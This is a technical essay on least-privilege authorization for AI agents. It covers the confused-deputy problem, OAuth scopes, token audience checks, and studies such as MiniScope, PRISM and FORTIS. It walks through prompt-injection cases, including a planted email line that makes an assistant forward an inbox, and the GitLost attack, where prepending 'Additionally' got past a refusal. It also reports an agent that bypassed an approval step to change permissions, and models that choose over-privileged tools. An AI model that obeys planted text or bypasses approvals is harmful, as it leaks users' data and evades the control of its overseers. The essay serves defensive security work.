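Capabilities don't prevent every such attack either. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) summarises work by Rajani, Garg and Rezk on attacks in which the attacker never has to name a forbidden file. The attacker may supply a value that the deputy writes to a protected place, or control a condition that determines which permitted write happens. The researchers propose tracking everyone who influenced a value or a branch of the program, and comparing them with the file's owner before each write. Their proof covers a small, simplified programming language, where such tracking is much easier than in a language model.

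### A planted instruction with every scope in place

Suppose the user has approved mail.send so that the assistant can answer Dana. It now holds:

G = {mail.read, mail.send, calendar.read, calendar.write}

Dana's next email contains a planted line telling the assistant to forward the inbox to an outside address. The model follows it and proposes calls to list_messages, which requires mail.read, and send_message, which requires mail.send. Both scopes are in G, so the calls pass the subset check and the assistant sends the inbox outside the company unless a policy rule about recipients stops it.

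| Question about the call to send_message | Answer | What settles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the token valid and meant for this server? | Yes | Token validation |
| Does the assistant hold every scope the tool requires? | Yes | Subset check |
| May the user send her own mail to this address? | Yes | Check of the user's permissions |
| Did someone entitled to direct the assistant ask for this message? | No | None of these checks |

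Checking the requester doesn't help, because the user is the only requester the server knows of. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), this differs from the traditional problem because it is clear that the agent serves the user, but unclear what she intended.

The case still fits a general definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), in which a deputy has a privilege that another party lacks and uses it as a consequence of that party's request. Here, that party is whoever wrote the planted line. To apply the definition, software would need to know which sentences in the model's input led to the tool call, and the call doesn't include that information.

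Surapani and colleagues recommend separately tracking who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. A server would then allow a call only if the content that influenced it was permitted to trigger it. This would stop the forwarding, but a strict version would also stop the reply to Dana, because her email influences that reply too. ChainCaps, which attaches budgets to data, had a similar problem with harmless tasks.

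The misleading request can also come from another agent. Suppose the assistant lacks files.delete and asks a clean-up agent that has it to delete a file. If the clean-up agent accepts the request as legitimate, it deletes the file. The subset rule for handing on authority never applies, because the assistant hasn't received any scope. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes language models as particularly susceptible because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

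### Consent for one client that benefits another

Authority can also reach the wrong party while software is issuing tokens, without any language model being misled. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes this for proxy servers, which connect agents to another company's service. Suppose a proxy gives agents access to an online file store. The file store's authorization server knows the proxy by one fixed client identifier, whichever agent is using it. An attack can then go as follows:

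1. The user connects her assistant through the proxy and approves access on the file store's consent screen. The authorization server leaves a cookie in her browser that records her consent for the proxy's identifier.
2. The attacker registers his own client with the proxy, gives a return address he controls, and sends the user a link.
3. She clicks it. The authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
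4. The authorization server sends a code to the proxy, which generates a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address.
5. The attacker exchanges this code for a token and uses the file store as if he were the user.

A user agreed to let her own assistant use a file store, and an attacker's client could use that permission too because the file store couldn't distinguish the client from the assistant.

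The remedy is to have each user consent to each client separately. The proxy keeps a list of the clients each user has approved and checks it before contacting the file store. If a client isn't on the list, the proxy shows the user a page with the client's name, the scopes it wants and the address that will receive the token. That address must exactly match the one the client registered. This adds one page for each new client, and the page protects the user only if she reads it. An attacker could also register his client under a familiar name.

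According to WorkOS (2026), the July revision of MCP deprecates the kind of registration used in step 2. Clients should instead publish a document about themselves at a web address. An attacker can presumably publish one too, so the proxy still needs the user's consent for each client.

### Tokens meant for a different service

A tool server that doesn't check which service a token was issued for may accept a token issued for another service because the scope names match. For example, whoever controls a company's lunch-ordering service could use an employee's token for that service to read her calendar through the tool server.

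The problem gets worse if the tool server also forwards the token to the calendar service behind it. MCP's guidance forbids this practice, called token passthrough. The calendar service may wrongly treat the token as already checked by the tool server, and its logs may show the request as coming from the wrong program. Clients that can use such tokens directly with the calendar service also bypass any limits the tool server places on requests.

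An audience check prevents this. A token's audience is the service that may accept it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to name the server in a "resource" parameter when it requests a token, and requires the server to reject tokens that weren't issued for it. To use the calendar service, the tool server must act as a client itself and obtain a separate token.

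Audience checks block almost no useful work, since a legitimate client can request a token for the right server. But the authorization server has to support the parameter, and WorkOS, which sells login software, says many implementations still omit both the parameter and the server's check. These checks don't stop the planted email, because the user's own assistant makes the call with the correct token.

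### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub Agentic Workflows let a language model respond to events in a code repository. In July 2026, the security company Noma Labs published an attack on them called GitLost. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the targeted workflow, which started when someone assigned an issue (a public report or request). The workflow could read the issue and the organization's other repositories, including private ones, and could post a public comment.

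The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. It told the agent to fetch a file from a private repository, and the agent posted the contents in a public comment. The model had refused the instruction until the researchers put "Additionally" in front of it.

This attack works the same way as the planted email, and every operation was within the agent's permissions. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma used its own repositories and that the attack needed a workflow with broad permissions. The test therefore shows that such a leak is possible, but not how many organizations were exposed to it. Microsoft (2026) has seen real injection attempts in public repositories, though these don't show how often the method works. Some attempts put instructions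 in HTML comments, which a browser hides but a model reads.

GitHub had designed the product assuming that agents would misbehave. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent can only read, and its proposed changes wait until it has finished. Ordinary code then removes changes that the workflow's author didn't allow, limits how many remain, and filters their content for secrets. These checks would stop a flood of comments, but they could miss the leak, because the workflow was meant to post a comment and text from a private file needn't look like a secret. GitHub said in March that it planned further controls based on whether a repository is public or private, which would address the leak more directly.

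A narrower token would also help in the similar GitHub attack described at the start. Since June, workflows can run on a built-in token instead of a person's long-lived one, according to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026). *GitInject* (2026), a study of such attacks, describes the built-in token as giving access to the workflow's repository. However, an agent with only that token couldn't do legitimate work that spans several repositories.

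### An agent that was trying to help

An agent can exceed its authority without an attacker. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an agent that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request and called the endpoint that changes permissions.

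This is one developer's brief account, and he doesn't say whether the call succeeded. If it did, the tester would have gained access that only the owner or an administrator could give. There were no planted instructions, so filtering for them wouldn't have prevented this.

### Why the Salesloft Drift theft was different

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Salesloft confirmed that intruders had entered its development platform between March and June and taken the tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's client notice, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

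The attackers presented the Drift chat agent's tokens themselves and didn't have to mislead the agent, so this was not a confused deputy attack, even though Drift was an AI product. Google said the attack did not involve a flaw in Salesforce, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) likewise lists a manipulated agent and a replayed token as separate threats.

The two problems need different remedies. Binding tokens to a secret key, as described earlier, protects against theft but not against the planted email, because the assistant has the key and uses it properly. Teaching a model to ignore planted instructions wouldn't have protected Drift's customers.

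### Giving the agent its own identity

Letting an agent borrow an administrator's account is the quickest way to make it useful, but Vuppala recommends giving the agent its own identity and a dashboard connection that can only check who has access. A separate service changes permissions only after the approver's decision is recorded. It takes the account and the access level from that record, not from the agent.

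The dashboard can then block a direct attempt to change permissions, whether a deadline, a planted instruction or the model's own reasoning led to it. The log also records that the agent made the attempt, which it wouldn't if the agent used an administrator's account. But requiring approval causes delays, and if the owner is away and nobody else can approve the change, the employee misses her deadline.

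A separate identity doesn't stop the planted email from working, because the assistant's own scopes include mail.send. A separate identity with broad permissions can even increase the risk, as when the assistant gained access to all 400 mailboxes.

### Authority for a single request

Vuppala also ties authority to one request. For example, an employee asks for access to a dashboard, and the agent shows her what it will submit. Her confirmation creates a record of the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. The request system accepts a matching submission once. If the reply gets lost and the agent repeats the submission, it receives the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The authority expires if the agent doesn't use it.

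The office assistant's user would confirm a particular reply to a particular address. Forwarding the inbox wouldn't match that confirmation, so the mail server would refuse it. This is close to Hardy's solution, because the permission and the thing it applies to arrive together.

The agent must not be able to confirm the request itself. Vuppala suggests a fingerprint or a passkey for riskier actions. Confirming every email would take away much of the benefit of having an assistant, so the method suits rare and consequential actions better than routine mail. It also requires the receiving system to store and compare such records, which a mail server that checks only scopes can't do.

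### Forbidding combinations of scopes

Reading the inbox and sending mail are each fairly harmless alone. *GitInject* cites the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The office assistant gets the first two from mail.read and the third from mail.send.

A company can therefore list forbidden sets of scopes and refuse any granted set that contains one of them. If {mail.read, mail.send} is on the list, G may include either scope but not both. The server has to apply this rule to G, or to all the scopes the agent has used during the task. Checking each tool's required set separately would miss the combination, because list_messages requires only mail.read and send_message requires only mail.send.

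The attack in the planted email then fails, but so does the request "Answer Dana", which needs both scopes. The user could start a new task with only mail.send and dictate the reply, but the assistant would not have read Dana's message.

The list must also cover less obvious ways for data to leave. Suppose the calendar emails an invitation to every guest. An agent with mail.read and calendar.write could copy a confidential message into a meeting and invite an outsider. Forbidding that pair would prevent this, but it would also disable book_from_email, which requires exactly those two scopes. A rule restricting outside guests would block less legitimate use, but enforcing it would require checking the call's arguments.

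*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan's paper at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, combines such prohibitions with two other limits. Each role has a maximum set of permissions, a classifier selects the ones that suit the current task, and the company's policy forbids certain combinations. The prohibitions deal most directly with a planted instruction, because the classifier may well select both mail scopes for a task like answering Dana. The system can also run without blocking anything and record requests that don't fit the task.

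Noyan built a dataset of 600 invented workplace tasks, each labelled with the fewest permissions it needs out of 15. Revising the tasks and the company policy together reduced conflicts with the role limits from 46 to 3. This shows that writing out tasks can expose gaps in a policy. Noyan states that it doesn't prove the architecture works, and it leaves open how many attacks the prohibitions would stop.

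*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges a drawback for open-ended work, such as finding the cause of a system failure, where the agent discovers what it needs as it works. Granting too little stops the work, while granting extra tools in advance may give the agent nearly everything its role allows. The paper describes a planned comparison of four configurations, from no enforcement to all three limits together.

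## Can the smallest sufficient set of scopes be found?

A task often has one smallest sufficient set of scopes, so an agent can be granted exactly what the task needs. But when a service accepts different scopes for the same operation, a task can have several smallest sets, each allowing something the others don't, and someone has to decide which extra authority matters least.

### Footprints, sufficient grants and minimal grants

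Let T be the set of operations a task needs. As before, the footprint F(G) is the set of all operations that the scopes in G permit.

- A grant G is sufficient if T ⊆ F(G).
- A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint that lies inside F(G) and is smaller.

The comparison uses footprints because comparing scope names can give misleading results. The sets {adsense} and {adsense.readonly} have no member in common, but adsense permits everything adsense.readonly does.

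The smallest sufficient set is easy to find with the office assistant's four original tools, because each operation has only one scope that allows it. The smallest set for adding the meeting from Dana's email to the calendar is mail.read and calendar.write.

Now suppose the company adds a tool that looks up a colleague's address. People need addresses both to write messages and to make sense of guest lists, so the server accepts either mail.send or calendar.read:

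```
mail.send:      send mail  +  look up an address
calendar.read:                look up an address  +  read the calendar
the task:                     look up an address
```

Both grants are sufficient and minimal. They are also incomparable: neither footprint contains the other, so neither grant is smaller under the definition. A user who worries about messages going out in her name would prefer calendar.read, while a manager whose calendar reveals a planned takeover might prefer mail.send.

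### How often a task has several minimal grants

Xu measured this on the authorization tables that Microsoft and Google publish. The Microsoft data consist of 22,305 endpoint bindings, which connect Microsoft Graph's endpoints (the addresses programs call) with 919 permissions. The Google data cover 23,852 methods in 517 APIs.

No public record shows which tasks deployed agents perform, so Xu generated tasks from the tables. A Graph task is a group of 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses begin with the same two parts. A Google resource task contains all the methods for one kind of resource, where there are 2 to 25. For comparison, Xu drew random sets of methods from single Google APIs. A program then listed every minimal grant for each task.

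| Tasks | Number | Share with more than one minimal grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graph, delegated permissions, work accounts | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, application permissions | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, delegated permissions, personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, two random methods | 8,340 | 4.0% |
| Google, three random methods | 8,340 | 3.7% |
| Google, five random methods | 8,340 | 3.4% |

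Google's rate is about a tenth of Microsoft's, probably because Google divides each service into finer scopes.

These percentages describe the tables under one way of grouping operations, so they don't measure how often a working agent faces such a choice. Many tasks also repeat the same choice, as the 147 ambiguous tasks in the first row involve only 51 distinct sets of competing grants, and the 90 ambiguous Google resource tasks only 24. Xu is the paper's only author, but the counts need no human labelling or language model, so others can repeat them from the two public downloads. A third collection of API descriptions produced no ambiguous tasks in 1,500, mostly because it records how programs log in rather than what they may do.

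The tables also leave out limits on individual resources, such as whether a scope covers all calendar events or only public ones. According to Xu, adding this detail could only make more grants incomparable. For delegated permissions, the footprint is an upper bound, since Microsoft also takes the user's own permissions into account.

### A narrow scope that writes and a wide one that mostly reads

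BigQuery is Google's service for analysing large datasets. Two minimal grants let an agent read information about a BigQuery project:

| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods it authorizes | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Other methods | 142 | 504 |
| Services it reaches | 10 | 27 |

If the main fear is that a planted instruction will make the agent destroy data, cloud-platform.read-only is the better choice. The bigquery scope exposes less data, so it is better if the main fear is that the agent will read something confidential and pass it on.

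By Xu's count, a scope called "read-only" authorizes 61 methods that change something. Xu identifies such methods mainly by the type of web request they use, but Google uses the same type for some methods that only read. Xu tried to exclude those, but some may remain in the count.

The gap between competing grants can be much larger. One minimal grant for editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel allows 6 operations, and another allows 265. Two minimal grants for managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, allow 248 and 12,247 operations.

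Xu measured incomparable grants in four ways: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services, and whether the grant reaches any administrative functions. One grant was smaller on one measure but larger on another in 28.7% of the Google pairs, and in 23.4% and 15.7% of the pairs in the two large Graph groups. In nearly all the other pairs, one grant was no larger on any measure and smaller on at least one. So the measures often agree on which grant is smaller, even when comparing footprints doesn't show this.

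### Two permissions at level 4

A simpler way to force an answer is to give every permission a level and choose the lowest. Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4. Suppose a program has to list and create permission grants, the records of which delegated permissions an application has. Either of these application permissions is a minimal grant for the task:

- Directory.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 355 endpoints
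- DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 11

Both have level 4, so software that compares only levels may pick either, and a reviewer who sees "level 4" can't tell which one the agent holds.

Microsoft's rating may still be right. According to the reference page *DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All*, the delegated version of this permission lets an app manage grants for any API. An agent with that power might be able to give another program access to people's mail, which is serious however few endpoints it involves. But the task requires this power, so both permissions include it. They differ in what else they allow, and Directory.ReadWrite.All adds more than 300 other endpoints.

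Microsoft assigned the same level to both grants in 67.4% of incomparable pairs of delegated permissions for work accounts, and in 74.4% of incomparable pairs of application permissions. But it also did so in about 61% of pairs in which one grant was clearly larger. When Xu counted each distinct pair once, the difference between comparable and incomparable pairs almost disappeared. The main problem is therefore that four levels are too few to tell hundreds of permissions apart.

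### How FORTIS builds in a single right answer

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model picks a more powerful skill or tool than a request needs. A skill here is a written document that tells an agent how to do a kind of task and where its limits are. Scoring the model's choice requires a right answer, and the researchers designed the test so that each request has only one.

FORTIS places skills and tools on five levels: observing, reading, modifying, executing, and bulk or administrative control. It covers email, online shopping and files, with 20 skills for each. Every request comes from a template that fixes the lowest sufficient level, and only one skill for the requested function exists at that level. For tools, the right answer is the sufficient set whose most powerful tool has the lowest level. If several sets tie, the one with the fewest tools is correct.

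Two of the researchers checked 200 requests and agreed on 193. Most of the other seven involved a choice between one coarse tool and several fine ones, much like choosing between Directory.ReadWrite.All and a narrower permission. The researchers discussed these until they agreed.

Ten models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the 600 skill choices and on 45.2% to 66.6% of the 1,543 tool choices. Most failures were choices with too much privilege, and the rest were missing or unreadable answers. The prompts didn't ask for the least privileged option, because Li and colleagues wanted to see what the models would do on their own.

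The tool results depend heavily on treating one labelled set of tools as the only right answer. FORTIS counts a choice as over-privileged if it contains any tool outside that set, even one at the same privilege level. In online shopping, no model matched the labelled set in more than 2.2% of cases. The models may have ignored the limits, but some labels may also exclude reasonable alternatives. The skill results are less affected because they compare privilege levels.

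### What six models chose

Xu gave six models, each from a different company, lists of grants to choose from. In the first experiment, every option was minimal. When the models saw only the permission names, they picked the grant that allowed the fewest operations in 54.6% of decisions and the one that allowed the most in 20.6%. When they also saw how many operations each grant allowed, they picked the one that allowed the fewest in 79.9% of decisions.

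The second experiment used 285 Graph tasks and mixed the minimal grants with larger ones. Xu told the models to choose the option that granted the least additional authority.

| Outcome | Share of 1,708 decisions |
| --- | --- |
| The grant was minimal | 99.0% |
| It had the fewest operations of all the options | 74.1% |
| It was the smallest on all four measures | 66.7% |
| Another option matched it on every measure and beat it on at least one | 22.1% |

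The models would score almost perfectly on a benchmark that tested only whether the grant was minimal. But in more than a fifth of decisions, the model passed over an option that was better or equal on all four of Xu's measures. No weighting of those measures would justify that choice, although someone might have a reason for it that the measures don't cover.

Differences between the tests may explain why the 99.0% seems to contradict FORTIS and the earlier benchmark cited by Parkinson and colleagues, in which 6 of 11 agents often picked over-privileged tools. Xu's models chose from a short list on which every option was sufficient, and they were told to minimise authority. A working agent usually has to write its own request, and it can ask for too little, too much or a scope that doesn't exist. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often models would request too much.

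The choices also weren't stable. When Xu repeated decisions five times with some randomness switched on, a model gave the same answer all five times in 73.7% of cases.

### MiniScope computes a set from the agent's plan

Ordinary code can do this job instead of a model. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a program that sits between an agent and services such as Gmail and Slack. It works as follows:

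1. MiniScope reads each service's documentation to learn which scopes authorize which methods. If everything one scope authorizes is also covered by another, it places the first below the second in a hierarchy.
2. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it wants to make.
3. A solver looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call. Scopes the user has already granted stay in the set.
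4. If the plan needs further scopes, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes before it adds the user's real credentials, which the agent never receives.

Step 3 is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Let x_v be 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

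Σ cost(v) · x_v

on the condition that at least one selected scope covers each call. Simply taking the narrowest scope for each call wouldn't always give the best result, because one scope may cover several calls. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

Zhu and colleagues weight each scope by the number of methods it authorizes. For the BigQuery task, this would favour bigquery, with 286 methods, over cloud-platform.read-only, with 565. The user would be asked to approve bigquery without learning that cloud-platform.read-only allows fewer changes.

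Adding up costs can make the solver select a grant that isn't minimal. Suppose scope A covers methods 1 to 10, B covers 2 to 11 and C covers 1 to 15, and the task needs methods 1 and 11. If each method has a cost of one, the total is 20 for A and B together and 15 for C, so the solver picks C. But A and B together allow only methods 1 to 11, while C allows those and four more. Counting each method once would avoid this, and Zhu and colleagues designed the solver to accept other cost models.

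The evaluation of MiniScope used invented requests for ten real applications and compared its solver with language models that picked scopes for the same plans. The commercial models, all from 2025, matched the solver's cost for 70% to 83% of requests, and the two open models for 20% to 34%. These figures measure agreement with MiniScope's own definition of cost, so a model that chose scopes with fewer write operations could score lower even if its choice was defensible. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it interrupted the user for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was.

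The solver also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their listed functions needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra methods allowed it to change and delete mail, although ChatGPT presented the connector as read-only. The companies may have changed these connectors since 2025.

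MiniScope minimises the scopes for the agent's plan, which may not be what the user wanted. If planted text leads the agent to add "delete this email", the solver correctly includes permission to delete. The protection then depends on the user refusing that permission. If the agent already has it, MiniScope doesn't prompt the user.

### PRISM removes tools to see what a task needs

An agent may also plan to use a tool that it could do without. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, test this by taking tools away in a sandbox, a simulated environment that they can reset after each run. They define how necessary a tool is as:

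Pr(success with the tool) − Pr(success without it)

In one example, an assistant with 47 tools has to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Its success rate fell from 93% to 5% without the tool for reading files from cloud storage, and to 8% without the tool for creating reports. Removing the tool that runs commands, the most dangerous of the three, made no noticeable difference, although the assistant had used it in 31% of runs. A method that counted past use would have kept it.

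Removing one tool at a time can't show that a task needs at least one of two tools. In the address example, the assistant can finish the task if either mail.send or calendar.read is removed, but not if both are. PRISM therefore also tests combinations. Since 47 tools have far too many combinations to try, it trains a model on 512 sandbox runs per benchmark and uses the model to predict the results for the rest.

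PRISM then groups similar tasks into roles, so administrators review a few sets of tools instead of one per task. When a new task arrives, PRISM picks a role based on the task's description. If the match is uncertain, it grants only the tools that the two likeliest roles share and asks the user about the rest of their tools. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

Across three benchmarks with 325 tasks and 160 tools, the results were:

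| | All tools | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of tools per role | 45.7 | 9.9 |
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| High-risk tools within an attacker's reach | 100% | 15.9% |
| Injection tests in which a high-risk action took place | 58.2% | 6.1% |

The small loss in completed tasks could be due to chance. But the benchmarks simulate a narrower range of situations than real work, and the researchers used models from 2024. The prediction model was right 88.7% of the time when one or two tools were missing, but only 81.4% when most were missing, the case that matters most for least privilege. If an agent's work changes, the roles become outdated.

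PRISM shows competing answers more openly than MiniScope does. For the bug-report task, it offered four other sets of tools that it rated about equally good. One let the agent comment on an existing report instead of creating a new one. The administrator chose the set that fitted the team's habits, which PRISM had no information about.

The two systems are hard to compare because MiniScope selects scopes, PRISM selects tools, and they were evaluated on different outcomes. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criteria for least-privilege mechanisms. They recommend measuring wrongly refused calls, user burden and delays as well as prevented attacks.

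### Choosing scopes one step at a time

An agent that uses step-up authorization doesn't know its whole plan at the start, so it may acquire a scope that turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose the assistant starts with no scopes and gets calendar.read to look up an address. It then has to send a message and gets mail.send, which alone would have covered both steps.

Xu tested how often this happens with 23,448 synthetic workflows of two to eight methods, each within one Google API. A program that always took the narrowest scope available found a minimal grant for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases, while one that always took the widest exceeded the minimum in 5.5%. So for Google's scopes, choosing step by step rarely grants more than the minimum as long as each choice is sensible.

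The result may not hold for Microsoft Graph, which Xu couldn't test this way, or for tasks that combine several APIs. It also covers only one workflow at a time, so it doesn't account for scopes an agent keeps from earlier tasks.

### When the vendor adds a narrower scope

The owner of a service can remove the need to choose between two sufficient grants by adding a scope that covers only the overlap of their footprints. The task lies within that overlap, so the new scope would be sufficient and smaller than either grant. For the address lookup, the company could add a scope called address.read.

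The new scope has to cover the whole task, however. Microsoft recently introduced AppRegistration.Create, which only lets a program register new applications. It is meant to reduce overuse of the broader Application.ReadWrite.All, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026). But in Xu's data, a program that manages registrations also needs Directory.Read.All. That combination reaches 297 endpoints, 20 of which change something, while Application.ReadWrite.All reaches 243, of which 153 change something. For this task, the narrower permission created a new choice between two grants, neither of which contains the other.

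### Who should choose, and from what

Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. For the office assistant, the approver should be the user when the grant covers only her own mail and calendar, and an administrator when it reaches other people's data. The agent shouldn't decide, because its choice can vary from one run to the next and planted text can influence it.

The choice of grant can also determine whether an administrator must consent. In 148 of the 565 incomparable pairs of delegated permissions for work accounts, only one grant required an administrator's consent. An agent that picked the grant itself could therefore avoid asking the administrator without breaking any rule. In such cases, the administrator should choose the grant, or at least set the rule for choosing it.

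Asking people about every pair would soon lead them to approve without reading. Software can first discard any grant that another matches or beats on every measure, which would settle most of Xu's pairs. A written company rule, such as "prefer the grant that can change less", can settle many of the others. People then need to decide only the cases that the rule doesn't cover or that could do serious damage.

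For those cases, the approver should see each remaining grant and what it allows beyond the task, F(G) \ T:

| Grant | What else the assistant could do | Could it change anything? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mail.send | Send messages in your name | Yes |
| calendar.read | Read all your appointments | No |

A complete list for BigQuery would include hundreds of methods, so the screen should show Xu's four measures and describe the most harmful extra operations in plain words. It should also state whose data each grant covers, because the number of methods can be the same whether a grant covers one mailbox or 400.
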